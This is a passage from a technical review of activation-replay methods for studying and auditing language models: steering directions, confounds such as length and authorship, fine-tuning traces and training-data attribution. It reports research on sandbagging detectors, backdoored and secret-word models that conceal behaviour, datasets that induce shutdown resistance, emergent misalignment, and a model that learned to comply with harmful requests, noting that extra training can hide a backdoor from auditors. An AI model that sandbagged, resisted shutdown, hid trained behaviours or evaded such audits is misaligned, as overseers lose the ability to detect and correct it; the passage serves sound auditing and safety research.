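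In the first 2,000 tokens, the reference solution had 97% of the steering vector's effect. This fell to 85% in the next 2,000 tokens and to 66% beyond 16,000. Both copies processed identical text, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. An eliciting prompt's direct influence may fade over a response in the same way. But Lu and colleagues measured effects on predictions, and effects on activations could follow a different pattern.

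### Who wrote the text

On-policy text comes from the model under study, and off-policy text comes from another model, a person or an altered version of the model. Off-policy text gives the researcher more control. The researcher can use two replies that have the same content and length and differ only in the behaviour, or replies that the model would refuse to write. But the researcher then records how the model processes text it might never produce.

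Replaying text that another model wrote can change the activations considerably. G. and Lindsey compared five instruction-tuned models, and each had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. This gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In another test, they kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced the assistant's messages with a different model's. The activation patterns that track surprise and entropy then lay in a part of activation space nearly orthogonal to the original one. G. and Lindsey didn't test whether behaviour directions shift in the same way, but if they do, a direction estimated from another model's text could miss the behaviour when the model writes its own.

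A model may notice text it didn't write without showing it, so a smooth continuation is poor evidence that the model treats the text as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced assistant messages in existing conversations and asked 14 models whether someone had tampered with them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement.

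On-policy text seems to help, but the measured gains vary. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning in part of the training raised the benchmark score only from 0.244 to 0.274. Anthropic tested whether off-policy training data explained why lie detectors generalise badly. Detectors trained on on-policy lies reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

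Using the same author for both sets probably matters more. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), tested detectors for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, the detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When both came from the same model, they caught 2% (0% to 8%). The detectors could also distinguish honest texts by one model from honest texts by another, so they had learned to recognise the author.

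These detectors used text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, not the activations of the model under study. The result doesn't show that a probe on activations would fail as badly, because activations might contain evidence of deception that embeddings lack. But replayed activations are computed from the same words, so clues to the author are available there too.

Ardoin and colleagues found that a linear classifier can use a model's activations to distinguish its own text from human text very accurately. They had Llama-3.1-8B summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, which kept the length and content similar to those of human summaries, and then replayed both sets. Linear discriminant analysis on activations averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.9999 when the replay included the original prompt and 0.9916 when it didn't. A simpler score, based on the probability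 the model assigned to each summary, did almost as well with the prompt (0.9919) but no better than guessing without it (0.4786). So authorship can affect activations even when this likelihood score doesn't reveal it.

The honest-against-honest comparison used by Lin and colleagues is easy to adapt when the sycophantic and frank replies have different authors. The researcher replays ordinary, frank replies by both authors and projects the activations onto the sycophancy direction. If the two groups score differently, the direction responds to something other than sycophancy, probably authorship. Using one author for both the sycophantic and the frank replies avoids this problem, even if that author is not the model under study.

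### One score or a score for each token

A replay gives an activation for every token, and the researcher can average these activations or examine them one by one. *SYNC* (2026), which steers models towards several personas at once, averages them over each response. Two responses to the same prompt can differ in length, vocabulary and format, so the paper's claim that their averages differ only in how they express the persona is too strong.

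The choice of tokens can reverse a result. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* tested sandbagging probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Putting the responses into a fixed answer template raised the AUROC by 0.207 when the probe used the average over the full response, but lowered it by 0.192 when the probe used only the last four tokens. The author trained a separate probe for each pooling rule, so the reversal could come from the probes as well as from the tokens. The author later corrected how the training responses were built, so the exact figures may need revision.

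Scoring each token shows where in the response a direction is active. Wang and colleagues did this for repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and for sycophancy. They used the activations of a few dozen units in the model's multi-layer perceptrons instead of the residual stream, and reduced them to a few dimensions. They replayed finished texts, plotted the path of the activations token by token, and compared it with regions typical of texts with and without the behaviour.

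In several of the repetition examples, the path moved towards the repetitive region while the model was processing a phrase for the first time. In the sycophancy examples, the path could enter the sycophantic region before the phrase that annotators had marked as sycophantic. The later phrase can't have caused this, because causal attention keeps later tokens from affecting earlier activations. The model may already have been heading towards the behaviour, or the earlier words may have resembled the openings of other sycophantic replies. The plots don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only a few examples. An average over the whole reply would have hidden the early movement.

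Per-token scores also matter for methods that act on single tokens. Herbster and colleagues, for example, steer only tokens whose projection falls below a threshold they compute from response averages. They checked that honest and dishonest responses also separate token by token, since a threshold that works only for averages would pick the wrong tokens to change.

### Matching the lengths

Length is one of the easier confounds to control in a replay, because the researcher knows how long every text is before recording any activations. It can matter a great deal, as in experiments by Lu and colleagues, who sampled four solutions to each of 512 maths problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They put the 914 correct solutions of at most 8,192 tokens in the positive set and the other 1,134 solutions in the negative set. Since 913 of the negative solutions were also correct but exceeded the length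 limit, the direction estimated from these sets mixes correctness with brevity, as Lu and colleagues intended.

They averaged activations over all the tokens in a set, using at most the first 8,192 tokens of each solution, so longer solutions again got more weight. The negative set also contained more activations from late positions. To separate length from correctness, they built two more directions and used each to train the model as before.

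| Contrast | Number of solutions | Accuracy over the first 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct against all others | 914 and 1,134 | Above the original model, with the highest peak |
| Short and correct against long and correct | 914 and 913 | Above the original model |
| Correct against incorrect, matched for length | 221 and 221 | Rises at first, then falls below the original model |

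The matched contrast paired each incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, which brought the average lengths of the two sets to within 78 tokens. The resulting direction was much less useful for training, while the contrast between short and long correct solutions still worked. Much of the original direction's benefit therefore seems to come from differences in solution length rather than correctness.

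The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the matched direction's poor result. When Lu and colleagues built the original kind of direction from only 64 solutions, training with it still raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 70.8%. The steering settings are a more serious concern. Lu and colleagues chose the layer and strength for the original direction and reused them for the other two, so the matched direction might have done better with its own settings. Matching for length also leaves the problems unmatched, so even the matched direction may partly separate hard problems from easy ones, the confound that Aamir and Bin Adil warned about.

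## What does the same text show in two models?

Replay can also compare two versions of a model. A researcher runs the same tokens through the model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and subtracts the activations token by token:

δₜ = hₜ(tuned) − hₜ(base)

Both models read the same tokens, so any difference in their activations must come from the weights. The text's length, wording, topic and authorship can't produce that difference by themselves. They can affect its size, because the new weights may change the activations more on some texts than on others.

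The tokens have to match exactly in both models, and a fine-tuned model may come with a different chat template or default system prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replays one response under two system prompts in a single model, then compares a hash of the response's token numbers (a short code that changes if any token changes) to confirm that both runs used the same response. The same check works for two models, but it should cover the whole input.

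Subtraction also assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing in both models, which is plausible after light fine-tuning but not after heavy retraining. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested a tool trained to describe Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words and rebuild them from the description. It worked about as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model as on the original, or better, but it was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, many of them code.

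### Splitting a shift into text and weights

Fine-tuning usually changes both what a model writes and how it processes text. Suppose a researcher asks a base model and a tuned model the same questions, records each model's activations on its own answers, and projects them onto a fixed sycophancy direction. The average score is 1.0 for the base model and 4.5 for the tuned model. Some of this difference may arise because the tuned model writes more flattering answers, which would score higher in either model. The researcher replays both sets of answers through both models to find out how much.

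| | Base model's answers | Tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed in the base model | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Replayed in the tuned model | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Write s(model, text) for the average projection. Adding and subtracting s(base, tuned text) splits the total shift in two:

s(tuned, tuned text) − s(base, base text)
= [s(base, tuned text) − s(base, base text)] + [s(tuned, tuned text) − s(base, tuned text)]
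= 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5

The first bracket is the text effect, because only the text changes. The second is the weight effect. If we instead add and subtract s(tuned, base text), the text effect is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0 and the weight effect is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5.

Both splits are correct. They differ because the text effect is 1.0 larger in the tuned model than in the base model, and the weight effect is 1.0 larger on the tuned model's answers than on the base model's. This difference is the interaction, 4.5 − 3.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.0. The clearest report gives 2.0 for text, 0.5 for weights and 1.0 for the interaction. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 for text and 1.0 for weights, which is simpler but hides the interaction.

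The new weights may appear to respond more strongly to sycophantic text only because each model scores higher on text it wrote itself. The scores of 1.0 and 4.5 come from models processing their own answers, while the other two come from models processing each other's. A starting level of 0.5, plus 2.5 for sycophantic text, 1.0 for the new weights and 0.5 for a model's own text, reproduces the whole table. G. and Lindsey's results on entropy make such an own-text effect plausible. Replaying sycophantic and frank answers written by a third author through both models would remove it.

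### What each baseline leaves in the direction

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, published a similar decomposition for prompts. They train fine-tuned models to describe their own hidden behaviours, and for this they need a direction that represents each behaviour. They record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. Task prompts come from the fine-tuning data and neutral prompts from a general set of instructions. With h̄ for an average activation, the three terms are:

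- task trace = h̄(tuned, task) − h̄(base, task)
- neutral trace = h̄(tuned, neutral) − h̄(base, neutral)
- base prompt difference = h̄(base, task) − h̄(base, neutral)

The task and neutral traces are weight effects, measured on task prompts and neutral prompts respectively. The base prompt difference is a text effect that exists before any fine-tuning. Each direction in the next table is h̄(tuned, task) minus a different baseline. The last column reuses the numbers from the sycophancy example, with task prompts in place of the tuned model's answers and neutral prompts in place of the base model's.

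| Baseline | What remains in the direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, neutral prompts | Task trace − neutral trace + base prompt difference | 1.5 − 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.0 |
| Base model, neutral prompts | Task trace + base prompt difference | 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 |
| Base model, task prompts | Task trace | 1.5 |

Kutsyk and Zieliński normally use the first baseline. It works well if the behaviour appears only on the task prompts, because the neutral trace then contains nothing relevant. This assumption failed for one of their models, which had learned to answer prompts such as "Name a place related to the number 91" with former German cities and had then begun to bring up German nationalism outside those prompts.

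Kutsyk and Zieliński examined the neutral traces with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens the vector promotes. At layer 32, 12 of the top 100 tokens for the German-cities model matched a list of German terms, including "Germany" and "Deutschland". Subtracting the neutral trace would therefore have removed part of the German signal, so they switched to the second baseline for that model. For a model that slipped poison into fish recipes and another that lied about trivia, no tokens matched the behaviour.

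The first two baselines leave the base prompt difference in the direction. If the task prompts are trivia questions and the neutral prompts are general instructions, the direction partly separates trivia from instructions, as it would without any fine-tuning. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced one behaviour direction with a random one, the model gave no correct self-reports. So the self-reports depend on the direction, but this control can't show which of its terms matters. The third baseline, plain two-model replay, removes the base prompt difference.

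### Traces on unrelated text

The neutral trace is useful to auditors because they can compute it without knowing what the model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

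The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through each fine-tuned model and its original version. For each of the first five tokens, they took the difference in activations at the middle layer and averaged it over the samples, which gave one vector per position. They decoded these vectors with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records what the model predicts next. At the best position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model.

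They also added each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. Across the models, the steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one of the cake models instead produced a "Cake Baking Method".

To test whether this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the decoded tokens and steered answers and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. A second AI model graded the result from 1 to 5. For comparison, another GPT-5 agent did the same task but could only question the models.

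| Information available to the agent | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The most likely explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by favouring cake-related text in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the tuned model's activations along the trace with the base model's. The tuned model then predicted its fine-tuning data less well. In two of three models it also predicted ordinary text better, which is expected if the trace is an unhelpful bias outside the training domain. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a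 similar effect.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With two ordinary texts per document, steered text was no longer much closer to the fine-tuning data than normal answers were. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well with the extra text, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop. Broad chat training left little or no trace, which suggests that these narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to audit.

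Fine-tuning on data mixed with pretraining data may also leave traces that an average activation doesn't show. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' scores for every possible next token on the same ordinary text and counted which tokens fine-tuning raised most often. Their method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio they tried, up to two parts pretraining data to one part fine-tuning data.

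### The training topic or the behaviour?

Averaging the difference in activations between the two models over unrelated text keeps whatever the new weights add in every context. This can include the topic and format of the training data, but may miss a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Patchscope would probably give the same tokens for a model trained on sound financial advice.

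This affects how to read the grades of Minder and colleagues. For the false-fact models, the agent had to identify only the core topic to get a grade of 2. For the six models trained on bad advice, it had to identify either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. Without asking questions, it reliably noticed the misaligned data or odd behaviour in only three of those six. The format of the training data also leaves traces. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, Kocher and colleagues found a group of tokens that were almost all fragments of capitalised words, apparently from the headings of the synthetic documents.

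A control model can separate the behaviour from the rest of the fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which compares weights instead of activations, ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors. It ranked the trigger just as high for the control, so the high rank was not evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the backdoored model only with the base model would not have shown this. They also found that extra training on ordinary text can hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs on such text.

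A faint trace doesn't mean a weak behaviour either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to train 61 small models to show one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could identify the quirk from activation differences still varied widely with the training method. The quirk was often among the hardest to identify in models that learned it during their original preference training, as part of a much larger dataset, and in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers.

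### Putting the difference into words

Lists of tokens leave much of the interpretation to the auditor. An activation oracle, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), can take a difference between activations as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The natural language autoencoders that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used don't need questions. One part turns a vector into a description, and a second part turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt vector matches the original.

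A tool that describes a model's activations in words could guess its answer from the text. To rule this out, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs the same text through three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions differ, and the text can't explain why because it is the same for all three. Across twelve such models, the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

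Blasi Núñez and colleagues put into words the differences between models tuned to have a secret word and the original models, using 20 secret words in each of four base models. The best positions were in the chat template and system prompt, before the user's message. Activations there can't depend on the message, so the secret word often appeared in the descriptions without a special prompt and before the tuned model had written anything. They also checked how often a model's descriptions contained other models' secret words. "Book" and "song" appeared for almost every model, so they were poor evidence of a secret word.

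Positions that revealed the secret word mostly did not reveal that the model was hiding something, and vice versa. An auditor who found only the word would know part of the training content but could miss the concealment. On three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad advice, the autoencoder beat an agent that could only question the models, but did less well on average than the other two activation methods:

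| Method | Financial advice | Medical advice | Extreme sports | Average grade (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steering | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questions only | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The agent's descriptions tended to open with a genre, such as a blog-style article with financial advice, and the agent rarely mentioned in its conclusion that the advice was harmful. The descriptions leaned towards topic and format, as the token lists did.

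The autoencoder had been trained only on single activations, not on differences between them. Further training on differences from six secret-word models raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven unseen models based on Qwen2.5-7B. Mentions of other models' words stayed mostly below 2%, so the improvement didn't come simply from naming more objects. With Gemma-3-12B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

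### Beliefs learned from first-person reactions

Two-model replay can also produce a direction for something closer to a disposition. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took six beliefs about the self from cognitive therapy, namely that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one belief at a time. They gave each model new situations with six possible replies, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability.

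The training covered only immediate thoughts, but it also changed the models' answers to questions about explanations of events, attention and coping. On these questions, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, from a baseline of 16.7%. The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable.

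To find a direction for each belief, the researchers ran the 12 test questions about immediate thoughts through the trained and untrained models and averaged the difference in activations at the last token before the reply. Training with a different random seed gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models. Adding the direction to the untrained model moved its choices on the other kinds of question towards the same belief. The largest shifts were 30% to 60% of the size of those produced by training.

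The high cosine shows that the change is reproducible, but much of that change could be common to all six beliefs, such as a switch to short, personal replies. Controls trained on neutral reactions to the same events chose "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often than the untrained models did, despite having no training on that belief. Models trained on "worthy" chose it another 5 to 17 points more often than the controls, so a comparison with the untrained model alone would overstate the effect of the belief. The published directions use the untrained model as their baseline. Subtracting the neutral control's activations instead should remove more of the shared change.

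The steering result is better evidence that the directions do more than make a model sound negative or positive. In most combinations of layer and strength, steering favoured the intended belief over the other two of the same tone. But the belief seems to depend little on the situation. When Wu, Li and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of what this model learned was therefore a preference for certain replies whatever the situation, much like the cake models' constant preference for cakes.

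## Can a direction find the training data behind a behaviour?

When a model learns an unwanted behaviour in training, its developer will want to know which examples caused it. Reading the data may not reveal them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but lead to an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. For a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%.

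Behaviour directions offer another way to search. Because a training example is already a finished text, a researcher can run it through the model before training starts and score its activations against the direction. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to predict the effect of whole datasets, including some with no visible trace of the trait. Tracing a behaviour to particular examples, however, requires a score for each one.

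### Projection difference

The simplest score is the projection of the training reply's activation onto the direction. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vector filter. The score does not account for what the model already does. A model learns little from a flattering reply if it would already have written something equally flattering.

Projection difference, which comes from the work on persona vectors, corrects for this:

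w · [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply in the training data, y′ is the model's own reply to x before training, and h is the pooled activation of each reply. Suppose that in one example the training reply and the model's own reply both score 5 on a sycophancy direction, while in another the training reply scores 3 and the model's own reply scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score from the training reply's score, which gives 0 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher.

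As with other matched pairs, the subtraction cancels much of the effect of topic but not of authorship, because the model wrote y′ and someone else usually wrote y. If one author wrote all the training replies, the authorship difference may add a similar amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. If there were several authors, it could rank one author's examples higher.

### A habit that OLMo 2 picked up

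Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. The model first learned to imitate example replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

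After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included an instruction about form. Both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

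To get a direction for this habit, Goodfire had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. The researchers kept the 150 prompts that drew harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint, and only with the instructions. They then computed two kinds of vector:

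- behaviour vector: b = average over the 150 prompts of [h(x, DPO reply) − h(x, SFT reply)]
- datapoint vector: dᵢ = h(xᵢ, accepted reply) − h(xᵢ, rejected reply)

The SFT checkpoint processes all of these replies, including those the DPO checkpoint wrote. The weights are therefore the same for every reply, and b contains only the text effect described in the previous section. Each of the 378,000 training pairs gets the score cos(b, dᵢ).

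Unlike projection difference, this method uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own reply, which suits DPO because DPO trains on that contrast. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of dᵢ, so a pair of nearly identical replies can score as high as a pair of very different ones if their small difference points along the behaviour direction.

Goodfire used layer 20, one of the two layers where adding b to the SFT checkpoint's activations had the strongest effect. This steering made the model comply with many more harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but had almost no effect when the requests lacked those instructions, which matches the original behaviour.

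The five highest-ranked pairs all involved requests for crude, sexual or mocking content, such as a poem ridiculing a public figure's looks. In each, the accepted reply complied and the rejected reply refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern. It is plausible that the direction found the training data behind the behaviour, but a direction that responded only to stock refusal phrases might well rank the same pairs at the top.

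### Retraining on edited data

The researchers therefore edited the training data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested the results on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful replies | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
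| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, slightly worse at maths |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data. Goodfire compared removing them with removing the same number at random and with two other rankings. One ranked pairs by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two replies. The other adapted LESS, a method that selects training examples whose gradients (the weight changes they would produce) resemble those of examples of the behaviour. Ranking by the direction worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed. Both other rankings worked better when the smallest number was removed, so the direction seems better at finding a large group of relevant pairs than at picking out the worst few.

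Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the considerable cost of building the direction, which required GPT-5-mini to score 3.2 million answers, more than four times the number of replies the judge scored. Two checkpoints each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with instructions and 100 times without. The direction is cheap only if it already exists or can be built with far fewer samples.

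The natural baseline for the 84% result is to drop four language models at random. Twenty models wrote the replies in the dataset. For each one, the researchers calculated what share of its accepted replies fell among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and then dropped the four models with the highest shares. Each ranking method picked a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant that compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour differences separately and takes the highest similarity. If all 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, far more than the 8% removed in the first test, so the two results need different baselines.

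### Formatting and length in the scores

Goodfire also looked for behaviours that nobody had specified in advance. It took random user prompts, computed the difference between the DPO and SFT replies to each, and compared these differences with a random sample of datapoint vectors. Two of the resulting clusters contained harmful requests that the model had learned to fulfil. The accepted training replies complied in one cluster and refused in the other, so the data had pushed the model both towards and away from complying. Another cluster reflected formatting changes, and another reflected wordier greetings.

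DPO did change the model's formatting and the length of its greetings, so these clusters are real findings. But the same surface differences can also affect the score for harmful compliance, which is a problem for someone who wants to find only that behaviour. Suppose the behaviour vector is (2, 1), with compliance on the first axis and length on the second. A training pair about a harmless question, in which the accepted reply is simply longer, has the datapoint vector (0, 4) and a cosine of 0.45 with the behaviour vector. A pair in which the accepted reply complies with a harmful request but is shorter than the refusal has the vector (2, −2) and a cosine of only 0.32, so the filter would remove the harmless pair first.

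Averaging over 150 prompts helps cancel differences that vary in direction from prompt to prompt. Length may be one such difference, since a harmful reply of at most 50 words can be shorter than a refusal, as in the example about the competitor. Refusal wording is harder to remove because the SFT checkpoint refused all 150 requests.

Accepted and rejected replies in the training pairs can also have consistent surface differences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) considers preference data in which one model writes every accepted reply and another writes every rejected one. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing then helps to predict which reply was accepted, and adding more data doesn't remove this bias. OLMo 2's pairs come from 20 models, which should dilute the quirks of any one model. But GPT-4o graded the replies, and the highest-graded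 one became the accepted reply, so stylistic preferences in its grading could still distinguish accepted replies from rejected ones.

### Combining a direction with gradients

Influence functions estimate how training on a text would change the model, whereas a projection only describes the text. Giving an example z a little more weight ε in training shifts the model's parameters by approximately −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a matrix that describes how the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters change.

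Standard influence functions use this shift to estimate how the loss on a test reply would change, so their results can reflect the reply's incidental wording. Kowal and colleagues describe a reply about violent revenge that also mentions identity checks and free-speech laws. Influence functions linked it to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food.

Their own method, Concept Influence, instead estimates how the projection onto a behaviour direction would change:

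change in w · h(test) ≈ −ε [∇(w · h(test))]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For the reply about revenge, this led to training texts about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Projection difference follows from this formula after three simplifications. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The second assumes that a change in activations on the training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt. The third replaces the remaining gradient with the difference between the activations for the training reply and for the model's own reply, which is plausible, but Kowal and colleagues don't prove it. The second assumption looks riskiest when the training and test prompts are very different, since learning a wrong answer in arithmetic might not affect a conversation about revenge in the same way.

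The experiments fit this explanation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples with each method, retrained the model either without the highest-ranked examples or on those alone, and had an AI judge score the retrained model for evil.

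Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Both projection methods beat standard influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which are close to the test questions. On wrong maths, projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy, however, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own reply helps.

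Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time needed to estimate the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend projection when the training data resemble the situations of interest and gradient-based methods when they don't.

On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, the vector filter did best, though it needed the least compute. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that improvement may come from using less data, because the evil score tended to rise with the amount of training, so a random 5% is the fairest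 comparison.

### When removing the top examples does nothing

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found much weaker effects in OLMo 3. They ran a scaled-down version of its supervised fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights on 25,000 documents, and studied seven behaviours that became more common. These included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the documents with a probe, an LLM judge, activation differences and gradients, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

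Refusal was the only behaviour for which removing the top-ranked documents clearly worked better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents tell someone that their feelings or concerns are valid, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents didn't make the model say this less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't change the share of answers with bold text.

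The methods did work when the harmful data formed a distinct group. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained.

| Ranking method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
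| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee think the failures occurred because fine-tuning didn't teach most of the seven behaviours. OLMo 3 had already been trained on assistant-style text, and almost any fine-tuning data may bring out that assistant character with all its behaviours. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. Refusal returned when they added the documents ranked highest for it to the coding data.

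These results conflict with Goodfire's less than they seem to. The behaviour in OLMo 2 was a loss of refusal, and refusal was the only behaviour that filtering could change in OLMo 3. The activation methods also differed, since Rosser and Lee scored each document by how much fine-tuning changed its activations, whereas Goodfire compared accepted and rejected replies in a single checkpoint.

If behaviours change in groups, directions may be more useful for predicting which ones will change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time, such as honesty, and measured how this affected 66 values. They checked whether values with similar representations changed together. The best activation-based measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the observed effects, against 0.05 for similarity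 between written descriptions of the values, but they still left most of the variation unexplained.

### What a successful retraining run leaves open

A ranking shows which texts most resemble the behaviour according to the score, so the texts at the top will often look convincing. Retraining without those texts tests whether the model would behave differently. In the financial-advice test, the gradient method removed slightly more harmful examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so counting the harmful examples removed would have wrongly favoured the gradient method.

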